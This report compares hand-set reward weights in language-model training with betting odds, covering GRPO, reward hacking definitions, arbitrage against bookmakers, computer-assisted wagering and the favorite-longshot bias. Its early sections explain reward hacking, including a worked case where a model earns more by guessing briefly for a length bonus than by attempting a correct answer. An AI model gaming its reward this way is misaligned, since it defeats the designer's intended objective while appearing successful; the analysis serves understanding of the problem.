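# Why reward weights fail under skilled optimizers, with evidence from betting markets

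## What reward weights and betting odds are

Reward weights are the numbers that the designer of an AI training run multiplies separate scores by before adding them into one total. A company that wants a language model to solve math problems correctly, legibly and briefly may score each property, weight the scores, and train the model on their sum. Designers usually choose the weights by judgment. Training then searches, over many thousands of trials, for the behavior that earns the highest total, which is sometimes behavior the designer never wanted.

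A bookmaker's odds also set a payoff for each possible result of a race, and skilled bettors look for results that pay more than their chances warrant. About a century of betting records shows who exploits errors in odds and which errors last, whereas the record for AI training covers only a few years. No established literature connects the two subjects, so the comparison has to rest on the arithmetic they share.

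### Training by reward

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses what to do. Formally, it is a function that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation, and in modern systems a neural network computes it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as a first example. The situation is the current room temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The designer writes the reward, which is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, but does not write the rule for when to turn the heater on. At the start, the heater goes on and off at random. Over many trials, the training algorithm shifts the policy toward choices that earned more reward, until the policy becomes something like "on below 70, off otherwise".

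For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the whole answer is the action. The model has already been trained extensively on text. It generates an answer, a scoring program or a second model gives that answer a single number, and the algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more probable. Designers commonly add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it was before this stage of training. In this report, "optimizer" means whatever searches for high payoff, which is the training algorithm together with the model in this case and the bettor in a betting market.

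### The weighted sum

When a designer cares about several properties, each one becomes a reward component, a scored property of the answer. The total is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

where each r is a component's score and each w is its weight. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, train models on math problems with three components: whether the final answer is correct, whether the response follows the required format, and whether it keeps to a length limit. Suppose that each scores 0 or 1 and that the weights are 1.0, 0.1 and 0.2. A correct, well-formatted answer that runs too long earns 1.1. A wrong answer that is short and well formatted earns 0.3.

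Summing the rewards discards information. Yuan and colleagues point out that, with equal weights, an answer that is only correct and an answer that is only well formatted receive the same total, so the training algorithm cannot distinguish them. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) calls the component that measures the task itself the primary reward, and components added to encourage a desirable property auxiliary rewards. Here, correctness is the primary reward, and format and length are auxiliary rewards.

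Published weights vary a good deal. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) gives 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.1 for good formatting, so the four possible totals are 1.1, 1.0, 0.1 and 0. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, gives accuracy and format the same weight. The company later added a third component, the share of words in the model's written reasoning that are in the target language, because the model had been mixing English and Chinese. This component slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it, deliberately trading some performance for reasoning that people found easier to read.

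Much current training turns these totals into updates with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the algorithm samples a group of answers, 64 in that paper and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and scores them all. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage:

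Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less so. Take a group of four answers that earn 1.1, 1.0, 0.1 and 0. The mean is 0.55, the standard deviation is about 0.50, and the advantages come to roughly 1.09, 0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. Doubling every weight would double both the gaps and the standard deviation and leave the advantages as they were, so under GRPO only the ratios between weights matter. (The same division can also distort those ratios, depending on how much each component varies within a group.)

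### The arithmetic of odds

Decimal odds state how much a winning bet returns per unit staked, with the stake included. At odds of 2.00 a winning bet of 10 returns 20, a profit of 10. If the outcome has a true chance p and the odds are o, the bettor gains o − 1 with probability p and loses 1 otherwise. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, write out the expected profit per unit:

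p(o − 1) − (1 − p) = p·o − 1

A bet at odds o breaks even on average when its chance of winning, p, equals 1/o, so 1/o is called the implied probability. Fair odds are 1/p, and operators pay less than that. Kaunitz and colleagues give the example of American roulette, where red has an 18 in 38 chance of coming up. The fair odds are 2.11, but the casino pays 2, so it expects to keep about 5.3 cents of every dollar bet.

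A race between two horses works in the same way. Suppose horse A wins 60% of the time and horse B 40%, and a bookmaker offers 90% of the fair odds on each.

| Horse | True chance | Fair odds | Offered odds | Implied probability | Expected profit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 0.667 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.40 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 0.444 | −0.10 |

The implied probabilities add up to 1.11, and the excess over 1 reflects the bookmaker's margin, the share of stakes the bookmaker keeps. If customers stake 60 on A and 40 on B, the bookmaker pays out 90 whichever horse wins and keeps 10.

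Now suppose the bookmaker has misjudged the race and B's true chance is 0.50. A bet on B has an expected profit of 0.50 × 2.25 − 1, or 12.5% of the stake. The odds on B are mispriced: after removal of the margin they imply a chance of 0.40, and the real one is higher. A smaller error would have been harmless to the bookmaker. With a true chance of 0.42 the odds are still wrong, but the bet loses 5.5% on average, because the chance has to exceed 0.444 before anyone can profit. The margin shelters small mistakes. (Dividing each implied probability by their sum, the simplest way to remove the margin, assumes that the operator spreads it evenly. Real odds often fail that assumption, since bets on unlikely outcomes tend to return less than bets on likely ones, a pattern called the favorite-longshot bias.)

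### Fixed odds and pool odds

The bookmaker in this example offers fixed odds. Once a bettor accepts the odds, they stay the same for that bet, whatever anyone else does later. The bookmaker may change the odds for the next customer, and often does so to even out the stakes on the two sides.

Racetracks in many countries instead use pool betting, also called parimutuel betting, which the Paris entrepreneur Joseph Oller invented in 1867. All stakes go into one pool, the track deducts its margin (here called the takeout), and the holders of winning tickets divide the rest in proportion to their stakes. The bets themselves determine the odds, which become final only when betting closes.

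Suppose bettors put 700 on horse A and 300 on horse B, and the takeout is 15%. The track pays out 850, so B's odds are 850/300, or 2.83. If B's true chance is 0.40, a bet on it earns about 13% on average. In a pool, exploiting an error like this shrinks it. If someone puts another 100 on B, the payout rises to 935, 400 units now share it, and the odds fall to 2.34. At those odds, a bet on B loses 6.5% on average.

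### A weight is a payout

For components that score 0 or 1, a policy's expected reward is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ, where pᵢ is the chance that the policy's answer earns component i. Each term is a payout multiplied by the chance of collecting it, like p·o in the betting formula. A designer therefore can't tell from the weights alone what training will favor, because a large weight on something the model rarely achieves can count for less than a small weight on something it achieves every time.

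With the same weights of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.2, a model facing a problem too hard for a short answer can either write out full working, which succeeds with chance p but forfeits the length reward, or guess briefly, which is always wrong but earns 0.2. It gets the format reward either way. Writing out the working is therefore a bet that gives up a sure 0.2 for a chance at 1.0, at decimal odds of 5 and an implied probability of 20%. If p is below 20%, guessing has the higher expected reward. Li and colleagues reach a condition of the same form when they ask which behavior a designer should want. If the designer values correctness at w_P and brevity at w_A, and an attempt succeeds at rate ρ, the attempt is worth more than certain brevity exactly when ρ·w_P > w_A.

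Hand-set rewards resemble fixed odds much more than pool odds. A format bonus of 0.1 adds the same amount to the first answer that earns it and to the millionth. GRPO's comparison within groups does not change the size of the bonus. When every answer in a group has the right format, subtracting the group mean cancels the bonus, but an answer that gets the format wrong still falls the full 0.1 behind the rest. Some methods do change the weights during training. Yuan and colleagues propose one that raises the weights of components that lag or stagnate and lowers the weights of those near their ceiling. This makes the reward somewhat more like a betting pool, where an outcome pays less as more people bet on it.

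Reward weights differ from betting odds in three ways. Odds contain a forecast that anyone can check against how often the horse wins, whereas a weight expresses how much the designer values a property and has to be checked against the intended objective, which is seldom available as a number. Bettors at a racetrack also cannot make a horse faster, but a model gets better at a skill by practicing it in training, which changes the expected reward of every behavior that depends on that skill. Finally, a reward function has no equivalent of the betting margin. Bettors ignore small errors in the odds because the margin would exceed the gain, but in training even a slight difference in expected reward pushes the policy toward the behavior with the higher reward. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it does not set a threshold below which the policy stays unchanged.

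### Reward hacking

In ordinary use, reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that lowers the intended objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, which takes the form of a reversal test. Write J₁(π) for the expected reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) for its expected value under the intended objective. The reward and the objective are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

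J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

That is, the two measures rank the policies in opposite orders. The hard math problem meets this condition. If full working succeeds 15% of the time, it earns 0.25 on average while the guess earns 0.30, but a designer who wants correct answers would choose the full working.

Inaccurate weights do not always produce a reversal. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and that earns a reward of 1 for each room. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, the reward is wrong about the bedroom and kitchen, but it never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more reward than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 against 1) but is worth less to the owner (2.5 against 3).

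This tolerance depends on the robot following a definite plan. If the kitchen is again worth 2 but the robot can act at random, the same weights that passed the test earlier now fail. Cleaning the attic every day earns 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning only the kitchen, on eight days out of ten, earns 0.8 on average and is worth 1.6, so the reward favors the less valuable policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that, once the set of policies includes all the small variations in probability around some policy, any reward that distinguishes between policies at all either ranks every one of them exactly as the objective does or is hackable. For finite sets of policies, they found that a useful unhackable reward always exists, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that theorem by adding a condition. Language models sample their answers from a probability distribution, so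 the first result applies to them.

A reward can be hackable without being hacked, because the definition requires only that a reversal exist among the policies, and training may never come near it. The definition also counts policies that score badly but would serve the designer well. An optimizer is unlikely to find these, and missing them does little harm. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower one, under which hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the reward does worse on the true objective than a base policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. That version is closer to what people mean by a hacked reward, but it requires a trained policy and a baseline, whereas a designer can run the reversal test on paper with two imagined policies and a set of weights.

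## How skilled bettors exploit mispriced odds, and how operators respond

A bookmaker has to offer odds on every game, but a bettor can choose to take only the few that are too generous. Much of the profit in betting comes from this freedom. The football experiment by Kaunitz and colleagues shows that a bettor can profit from it without any forecasting skill.

### Using the bookmakers' own forecasts

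The method starts by estimating each result's true chance. For every game, Kaunitz and colleagues averaged the odds that up to 32 bookmakers offered on a result and took the inverse, which they called the consensus probability. They compared these probabilities with the results of 479,440 games played in 818 leagues between 2005 and 2015. The probabilities almost exactly matched how often each result occurred, apart from a constant gap that reflects the bookmakers' margin. Home wins came in about 3.4 percentage points less often than the consensus probability implied, and away wins about 3.7 points less often.

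The next step is to look for one bookmaker who is out of line with the rest. Bookmakers sometimes offer more than fair value to attract customers, or to draw money to one side of a game when too much has arrived on the other. The researchers placed a bet whenever

highest odds on offer > 1 / (consensus probability − 0.05)

Suppose the average odds on a home win are 2.00, so the consensus probability is 0.50. The threshold is 1/0.45, or 2.22. If one bookmaker offers 2.30, the estimated true chance is 0.50 − 0.034 = 0.466, and the expected profit is 0.466 × 2.30 − 1, about 7% of the stake. Odds of 2.10 would beat the average, but a bet at those odds would have an expected loss of about 2%.

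The team tested the rule four times, on past data and then on live odds.

| Test | Bets | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation on closing odds, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | 3.5% |
| Simulation on odds 1 to 5 hours before the game, 2015–2016 | 6,994 | 9.9% |
| Live odds, no money staked, 2016 | 407 | 5.5% |
| Real money, 2016 | 265 | 8.5% |

For comparison, the researchers simulated a bettor who picked games at random but took the highest odds available. This bettor lost 3.3% on the ten-year data, so taking the best odds is not enough to make a profit. The 3.5% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the value 0.05 after trying values from 0.01 to 0.1 on historical data. The second simulation avoids that problem by using later games, but it assumes that a bettor could have obtained all the odds displayed. When the researchers checked by hand, about 30% of the odds had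 already changed.

The real-money trial made $957.50. The trial and the unstaked bets together cover only 672 games, and randomly selected bets would have done at least as well about one time in eleven (p = 0.089). These results are consistent with the simulations but would not be enough on their own to establish that the strategy is profitable.

The team profited without knowing more about football than the bookmakers did. Its forecast was the bookmakers' own average, and it made money from individual firms whose odds departed from that average. Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, prove that a bettor can profit even with a worse forecast than the bookmaker's. For example, if a home team's true chance of winning is 0.50 and the bookmaker estimates it at 0.45, the odds, ignoring the bookmaker's margin, are 2.22 on the home team and 1.82 on the visitors.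 A bettor who estimates the chance at 0.70 is four times as far from the truth as the bookmaker, but bets on the home team and gains 11% on average. A bettor who estimates it at 0.44 has a far more accurate forecast, but bets on the visitors and loses 9% on average.

To profit, a bettor needs an estimate that falls on the same side of the bookmaker's as the true probability does. Hubáček and Šír therefore train forecasting models to make errors unrelated to the bookmaker's, even though this makes the models somewhat less accurate.

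A similar conclusion follows for training by reward, though this is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental finding. The training algorithm reinforces the answers that earned the most reward, so it can find a behavior that is rewarded too highly without representing what the designer wanted or why the weight is wrong.

### How much to stake

A bettor who has found a mispriced bet still has to decide how much to put on it. The Kelly rule, which the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published in 1956, gives the stake that makes the bettor's money grow fastest over a long series of bets. As a fraction of the bettor's capital, with p the chance of winning and o the decimal odds, the stake is

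f = (p·o − 1) / (o − 1)

The numerator is the expected profit per unit, so a bet with no edge gets no stake. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) uses the example of an even-money bet (odds of 2.00) that wins 52% of the time. The rule gives a stake of 4% of capital, at which the bettor's money grows by about 0.08% per bet. At 8% the growth disappears. At 20% the capital shrinks by more than 1% per bet in the long run, even though each bet has a positive expected profit, because gains and losses compound. If a bettor with 100 stakes 20% each time, wins one bet and loses the next, the capital goes to 120 and then to 96.

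Errors in the estimate are therefore expensive. If the true chance is 51% but the bettor believes it is 52%, the 4% stake is twice what it should be and growth is again zero. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice*, a 2021 review, recommends staking only a fraction of the Kelly amount whenever estimates are erroneous, and practitioners often use half. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) shows that staking a suitable fraction of Kelly on a raw estimate is equivalent to staking the full amount after shrinking the estimated edge to allow for noise. The bettor then optimizes less hard against a number that may be wrong, which is also one purpose of the KL penalty in training.

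### Models at the racetrack

In pool betting there is only one price for each horse, so nobody can compare 32 bookmakers. The bettor needs an independent estimate. William Benter, who ran a betting syndicate in Hong Kong, described how to build one in a report first published in 1994. Benter (2008), in *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, the reprinted version, combines a statistical model of the horses with the probabilities implied by the public's bets. In simplified form, the combined chance of each horse is proportional to

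(model's estimate)^α × (public's estimate)^β

with α and β fitted to past races, and the results rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose that in a two-horse race the model gives horse B a 50% chance and the public has put 30% of its money on B. With a takeout of 15%, B's odds are 2.83. A bettor who trusted the model alone would expect a profit of 42% and, by the Kelly rule, stake 23% of capital. If past races show that the model's and the public's estimates deserve equal weight (α = β = 0.5), combining them lowers B's chance to about 40%, the expected profit to 12% and the stake to 7%. Benter reported significant profits over five years of real betting, and Bloomberg's *The Gambler Who Cracked the Horse-Racing Code* later put the eventual total at close to a billion dollars.

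A bettor's own money lowers the odds in a pool, so even a large edge can yield little profit. In the first section's pool of 1,000 units, a small bet on horse B earned about 13% on average. As the stake grows, the expected profit peaks at 1.8 units on a stake of 29 and is gone by a stake of 61. A large operation therefore has to spread its money over many pools.

Today's successors to Benter bet by computer, a practice the American racing industry calls computer-assisted wagering (CAW). Elite Turf Club, a company through which such teams place their bets, told the California regulator in *Public Questions Regarding Computer Assisted Wagering* (2024) that it has between 12 and 20 customers at any time, and that each must stake at least $20 million a year. The firm that processes the bets can accept up to 2,000 per second from one client.

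Thoroughbred Daily News' *State of the Industry* estimates that computer teams place 20 to 30% of all the money staked on US racing. Total stakes on US thoroughbred races in 2025 were $11.03 billion, according to Daily Racing Form's *Though slight, betting handled declined once again in 2025* (2026), so the teams' share would be roughly $2.2 to $3.3 billion. (Thoroughbred Daily News itself says $3 to $4 billion, starting from a higher total.)

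Only the teams and the operators know the exact figures, but the economists Gramm and McKinney estimated the growth in *Gramm-McKinney Study Shows Late CAW Activity in NY Pools is Growing* by comparing two nearly identical bets at Aqueduct, a New York track. Both bets require picking five winners in a row, but computer teams could play only the early version, not the late one. Since the teams mostly bet in the final seconds, the economists measured how much of each pool arrived in the last betting cycle before the race. This share rose from 8.4% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025 in the early version, and from 2.2% to 9.4% in the late version. The gap, which approximates the teams' share, grew from about 6 percentage points to 19.

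Besides better models, the teams benefit from rebates, which Gramm and McKinney note often return half the takeout. With a 15% takeout, an ordinary bettor makes money only on a horse whose true chance is at least 18% higher than the public's bets imply. For a team that gets half the takeout back, 9% is enough. Elite Turf Club reports that Santa Anita, a California track, wants the teams to collect not much more than 90 cents for each dollar they stake. A team at that level loses money on its bets and needs the rebate to make up the difference.

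### Who profits on open exchanges

Racetracks publish little about individual bettors, but some prediction markets record every trade. On Polymarket, the largest by volume, users trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, so a contract's price is the event's implied probability. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 588 million trades worth $67 billion. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Only about 40% of users come out ahead, according to *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), an article by three of the same researchers in Investments & Wealth Review.

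The winners tend to use limit orders, which state a price and wait for someone to accept it, while the losers tend to use market orders, which accept whatever price is available. Hubáček and Šír instead give the advantage to the side that accepts prices, but their bookmaker has to quote odds on everything. A Polymarket trader can choose which markets to place limit orders in.

Kalshi, a US exchange, shows a similar concentration. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups the traders in its election markets by how often they traded. Those who made a single trade lost 55.9% of the money they put in. Losses were smaller among people who traded more, and only those with more than 5,000 trades made a profit, of 1.5%. These traders were 0.2% of users and accounted for 78.7% of the volume. Frequent trading may not have caused the better results, since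 people who keep losing have good reason to stop.

This difficulty also makes it harder to tell whether the winners are skilled. Akey and colleagues find that a user's performance in one month modestly predicts the next, but caution that this may reflect sample selection rather than skill. Accounts that quit after heavy losses drop out of the later data, so the accounts that remain are not a random sample. Other evidence of skill looks stronger. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) summarizes work by Gomez-Cram and colleagues, who classified Polymarket accounts as skilled on one set of events and then tested them on another. Of the skilled accounts, 44% kept the label, compared with roughly 10% of skilled managers in studies of mutual funds.

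The two findings are compatible. Gomez-Cram and colleagues divided the events at random, so a trader whose method worked for three months and then stopped could pass the test on both sets. The test is good evidence that some accounts have a real edge, but weaker evidence that the edge lasts.

### What operators do about it

A fixed-odds bookmaker loses money directly to every successful bettor. Its first protection is its margin, but Hubáček and Šír point out that the margin can only be so large, because customers leave if the odds are too poor. Its second is to move the odds to even out the stakes, which works even if the bookmaker doesn't know why its first estimate was wrong.

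Kaunitz and colleagues got past both protections by looking for odds generous enough to overcome the margin. Many of those odds moved before they could bet, but enough remained. Bookmakers stopped them by limiting their stakes. Within months of the first real bets, several bookmakers began to inspect their bets by hand, refuse them or cap them below the usual $50. One set a maximum of $1.25, which earns about 11 cents at a return of 8.5%. The researchers gave up, and argued that governments should either forbid such limits or make bookmakers disclose them. The practice is common among sportsbooks, according to Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*, but Polymarket does not restrict winners. Its users bet against each other, so the exchange does not directly lose money when one of them wins.

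A bookmaker who is losing money to a customer can close that customer's account. The designer of a reward function has no equivalent remedy, because the policy that exploits the weights is itself the product of training. Its rising reward looks like success until someone compares its behavior with the intended objective.

A racetrack takes its percentage whoever wins, so skilled bettors win money from the other customers rather than from the track. Elite Turf Club gives the example of a $100,000 pool with a 20% takeout, in which computer teams stake $20,000 and get back $18,000, or 90% of their stake. That leaves $62,000 for the people who staked the other $80,000, who lose 22.5% on average instead of 20%. Elite adds that if the teams were removed, the next most skilled bettors would win from the public in the same way.

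The timing of the bets causes as much anger as the losses. In a sample of races at Santa Anita, computer teams supplied about 17% of the money in the pools for picking the winner, but about 43% of the money that arrived in the last 60 seconds. The final odds appear 13 to 17 seconds after betting closes, so a person who backed a horse at attractive odds may learn only during the race that the odds have fallen sharply. Seven bettors have sued racetracks and betting-system companies over computer-assisted wagering. The defendants have asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Tupikova (2026), *Churchill Downs, NYRA and Stronach Move to Dismiss the Horseplayers' "Rigged Pools" RICO Suit*.

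### The New York restrictions

The New York Racing Association (NYRA), which owns 20% of Elite Turf Club, has gone further than most tracks in closing its pools early to computer teams. In 2021 it cut them off from the win pool two minutes before each race. A rule that took effect on February 11, 2026 limits every bettor to six bets per second during the last minute in nearly all other pools (Daily Racing Form, *NYRA sets date for implementation of further computer-assisted wagering restrictions*, 2026). That is about as fast as a serious bettor can go with generally available tools, but far too slow for a team that wants to place thousands of bets.

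| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Index of late odds movements | 5.95 (January 2026) | 2.59 (from mid-February) |
| Computer teams' share of stakes | 20–22% | 12–13% |
| Computer teams' stakes, Saratoga summer season | about $171 million (2025) | about $130 million (2026) |
| Other bettors' stakes, Saratoga summer season | about $704 million (2025) | $776 million (2026) |

By late May the teams' stakes had fallen by 48.4%, according to Horse Racing Nation's *CAW handle drops nearly 50% at NYRA amid new rules* ("handle" means total stakes in racing). Daily Racing Form's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026) reports that two of about 20 teams left, and that they account for the vast majority of the decline. The others adapted by placing most of their bets just before the cutoff, though quite a few still bet after it, at six bets per second.

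The index measures how much the odds move late in betting, not whether the final odds are more accurate or ordinary bettors lose less. A team that bets before the cutoff still takes money from the pool, but the public can see how its bets move the odds and respond.

NYRA acknowledged that the rule had cost it revenue. Daily Racing Form (2026) reported in April that total betting at NYRA's winter season fell by 23.9%, or $61.1 million. The computer teams accounted for 5 percentage points of that, roughly $13 million. Much of the rest may have had other causes, including nine race days that NYRA cancelled because of weather.

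Betting totals were much better in the summer. Daily Racing Form's *Saratoga 2026* (2026) reports record total stakes of $905.4 million for the season at Saratoga, NYRA's summer track. The teams bet $41.3 million less than the year before, and everyone else bet about $72 million more. NYRA's chief executive, David O'Rourke, credited the improved betting experience. Better weather may explain part of the gain, since rain forced NYRA to move only 17 races off the grass course, compared with 33 the previous summer. There is also no comparable track without the restrictions to serve as a control.

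## Why the favorite-longshot bias persists

Bets on unlikely winners (longshots) lose more on average than bets on likely ones (favorites). Researchers have been publishing evidence of this favorite-longshot bias since 1949. Skilled bettors look for mispriced odds, so a pricing error that everyone knows about should disappear, and this bias is the best-known exception.

### The racetrack record

Griffith (1949), in *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors*, studied 1,386 American races from 1947. He grouped the horses by their odds and multiplied the number of winners in each group by the odds. If bettors judge the chances correctly, this product equals the number of horses in the group, once the track's 13% deduction is added back. For example, a group of 100 horses at decimal odds of 10 should have ten winners. Griffith found more winners among the favorites than their odds implied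 and fewer among the longshots, with the crossover at about 5 to 1 (6.00 in decimal odds, which include the stake). The crossover was nearly the same in races from August 1934, when bettors had far less money.

Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, calculated returns, which Griffith had not reported, from all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States between 1992 and 2001. Betting at random lost 23% of the money staked. Backing the favorite in every race lost 5.5%, while betting on horses at 100 to 1 or longer lost 61%. A horse at exactly 100 to 1 has to win one race in 101 for its backers to break even, and a loss of 61% means such horses win about one in 259. The pattern was much the same in earlier American studies, in Australia, and in Britain, where bookmakers set the odds. Green, Lee and Rothschild (2019), in *Parallax and Tax*, found that American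 horses at 1 to 1 return 85 cents per dollar on average, and horses at 30 to 1 return 63 cents.

The economists Richard Thaler and William Ziemba made the bias widely known in a 1988 column, *Anomalies*. They considered betting a better test of rational pricing than the stock market, because every bet ends at a definite time with a definite value. They also suggested that bets on extreme favorites made a profit, but Snowberg and Wolfers found no such profit in any of their datasets. So although racetrack favorites are underpriced relative to longshots, an ordinary bettor who backs them still loses money.

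### What prediction markets add

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) tests for the bias in the same 588 million Polymarket trades that Akey and colleagues analyzed. It counts purchases below 10 cents as longshots and purchases at 90 cents or more as favorites, and calculates what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it until the outcome was known.

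The answer depends on how the trades are averaged. Polymarket groups related questions into what it calls an event. For example, the 2024 presidential election was an event with a separate question for each candidate.

| Method of averaging | Longshot return (95% interval) | Favorite return (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All money pooled | −19.35% (−46.99 to +8.30) | +0.83% (+0.60 to +1.07) |
| Each question counts equally | −6.30% (−8.38 to −4.22) | +0.28% (+0.24 to +0.31) |
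| Each event counts equally | +4.09% (+1.29 to +6.90) | +0.39% (+0.35 to +0.44) |

The largest loss is also the least certain. Its interval is wide enough to include a modest gain, probably because a few heavily traded events receive much of the weight. The loss in the second row is smaller but much more certain.

The loss becomes a gain in the third row because longshots do worse in events with many questions. Suppose one event has ten questions whose longshots lose 20%, and another has a single question whose longshots gain 30%. The average across questions is a loss of about 15%, but the average across events is a gain of 5%. The first average correctly describes the typical question, and the second the typical event. Neither describes the typical dollar, because bettors put a disproportionate share of their money on events where longshots did badly.

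The bias also varies by subject. Longshots in politics and cryptocurrency lost 13% to 46%, whether Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe pooled the money or counted each question equally, and favorites gained. Sports, which supplied more than half of the questions, showed no sign of the usual pattern. Sports longshots gained 2.4% when each question counted equally and 18.1% when the money was pooled, and favorites showed no consistent gain. The pooled figure for longshots is very uncertain (its interval runs from −75% to +111%), so it doesn't show that they are a good bet.

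The bias also depends on how soon trading will close. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million Kalshi trades from March to May 2026 on the winners of professional basketball, baseball and hockey games. Prices closely matched how often teams won between four hours and half an hour before trading closed, a period that covers much of the game, but not in the last ten minutes. In hockey, where the effect was strongest, teams priced between 10 and 40 cents in those last minutes almost never won, and teams priced well above 50 cents almost always did.

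Moshrefi suggests that people who have backed the losing team buy the other side as insurance and pay too much for it. That seems inconsistent with the prices, since such buying would push the leading team's price above its true chance, and the leading teams were too cheap. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Whelan (2025) gives an explanation that fits better. He thinks bettors overestimate the chance of a late comeback. He studied more than 200,000 soccer matches on Betfair, an exchange where bettors bet against each other. The average odds before a match were unbiased, but bets on longshots lost more and more as the match went on, even for people who posted their own offers instead of accepting someone else's.

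### Combined bets

Kalshi also sells combined bets, or parlays, which pay only if several results all occur. If the results are independent, the fair price is the product of the separate prices. A parlay on three teams priced at 60 cents each should cost 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 dollars, or 21.6 cents.

Moshrefi compared this product with the actual price of 12,639 combined bets. Every part came from a different game and from the period when single-game prices were accurate. With two to four parts, the median price was within 1% of the product. It was 1% too high with five parts, 7% with eight, 22% with ten and 31% with eleven. A buyer who pays 22% too much loses about 18% on average, even though each part is priced correctly. The longest combinations are rare, so their figures come from small samples.

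Moshrefi also found that combined bets priced at 30 cents won only about 24% of the time. Bets at that price probably have few parts, and such bets are generally priced about right, so some of this gap may be luck in a sample of 15 days. The finding that overpricing grows with the number of parts is firmer. It could reflect a hidden fee, a charge for the seller's risk, or buyers' liking for very large payoffs, but Moshrefi's data cannot separate these explanations.

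### Where the bias is absent or reversed

Green and colleagues list several markets without the usual bias. Studies of racetracks in Hong Kong, Japan and New Zealand found no bias. Several studies of bookmakers' odds on American team sports found a reverse bias, in which longshots returned more than favorites.

Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, report another reversal. The contracts they studied pay according to the day's highest temperature in one of ten cities. Two days ahead, longshots were slightly overpriced, by about 0.9 percentage points. Six hours before the usual daily peak, favorites priced between 75 and 95 cents were overpriced by about 10 points. Traders apparently became too sure of the most likely temperature once most of the alternatives had been ruled out.

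Any explanation based on a universal human trait has to account for these exceptions.

### Taste for risk or misjudged chances

A bettor may know that a horse at 100 to 1 is a bad bet and still enjoy the small chance of a large win. Alternatively, the bettor may believe that the horse has a 1% chance when it really has 0.4%. Snowberg and Wolfers point out that either explanation can be made to fit the odds on the winner exactly, so those odds can't be used to tell which is right. They therefore examined more complicated bets, such as the exacta, in which the bettor names the first two horses in order.

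If two horses are at 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, or 5 and 10 in decimal odds, bettors act as if their chances of winning were 20% and 10%, setting the takeout aside. If the 4 to 1 horse wins, the other's chance of finishing second is 0.10/0.80, or 12.5%, which corresponds to decimal odds of 8. Bettors who judge the two steps separately will accept odds of 5 × 8 = 40, or 39 to 1, on the two finishing in that order. The same method gives 10 × 4.5 = 45, or 44 to 1, for the opposite order. These are the average odds that Snowberg and Wolfers found in the data. Bettors with a taste for risk would instead see the pair as a single, very long shot and accept worse odds for the thrill.

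Across 197,551 exactas, the misjudgment model came closer to the actual price 57.9% of the time. For trifectas, which require the first three horses in order, it came closer 71.1% of the time. The test therefore favors misjudgment, though only moderately for exactas. But it assumes that bettors judge a complicated bet one step at a time. If they misjudge the chance of the whole combination at once, the two models predict the same odds.

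Moskowitz and Vasudevan (2020), in *What Can Betting Markets Tell Us About Investor Preferences and Beliefs?*, studied 36,609 basketball and football games and reached the opposite conclusion. They compared bets on which team will win with point-spread bets on the same games. In a point-spread bet, the favorite has to win by more than a stated number of points, set so that each side has roughly an even chance. The bias appeared only in the bets on the winner. If people had misjudged how good the teams were, both kinds of bet should be biased, so Moskowitz and Vasudevan attribute the bias to a taste for lottery-like payoffs.

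Their result rules out mistakes about how many points better a team is, but a bettor who knows that margin exactly can still overrate the underdog's 5% chance of winning. This error can't affect a point-spread bet, because neither side has a small chance of winning the bet. The model that Moskowitz and Vasudevan prefer also gives extra weight to small probabilities. Snowberg and Wolfers acknowledge that such weighting can be read as a preference, so the disagreement is partly about whether to call the same behavior a preference or an error.

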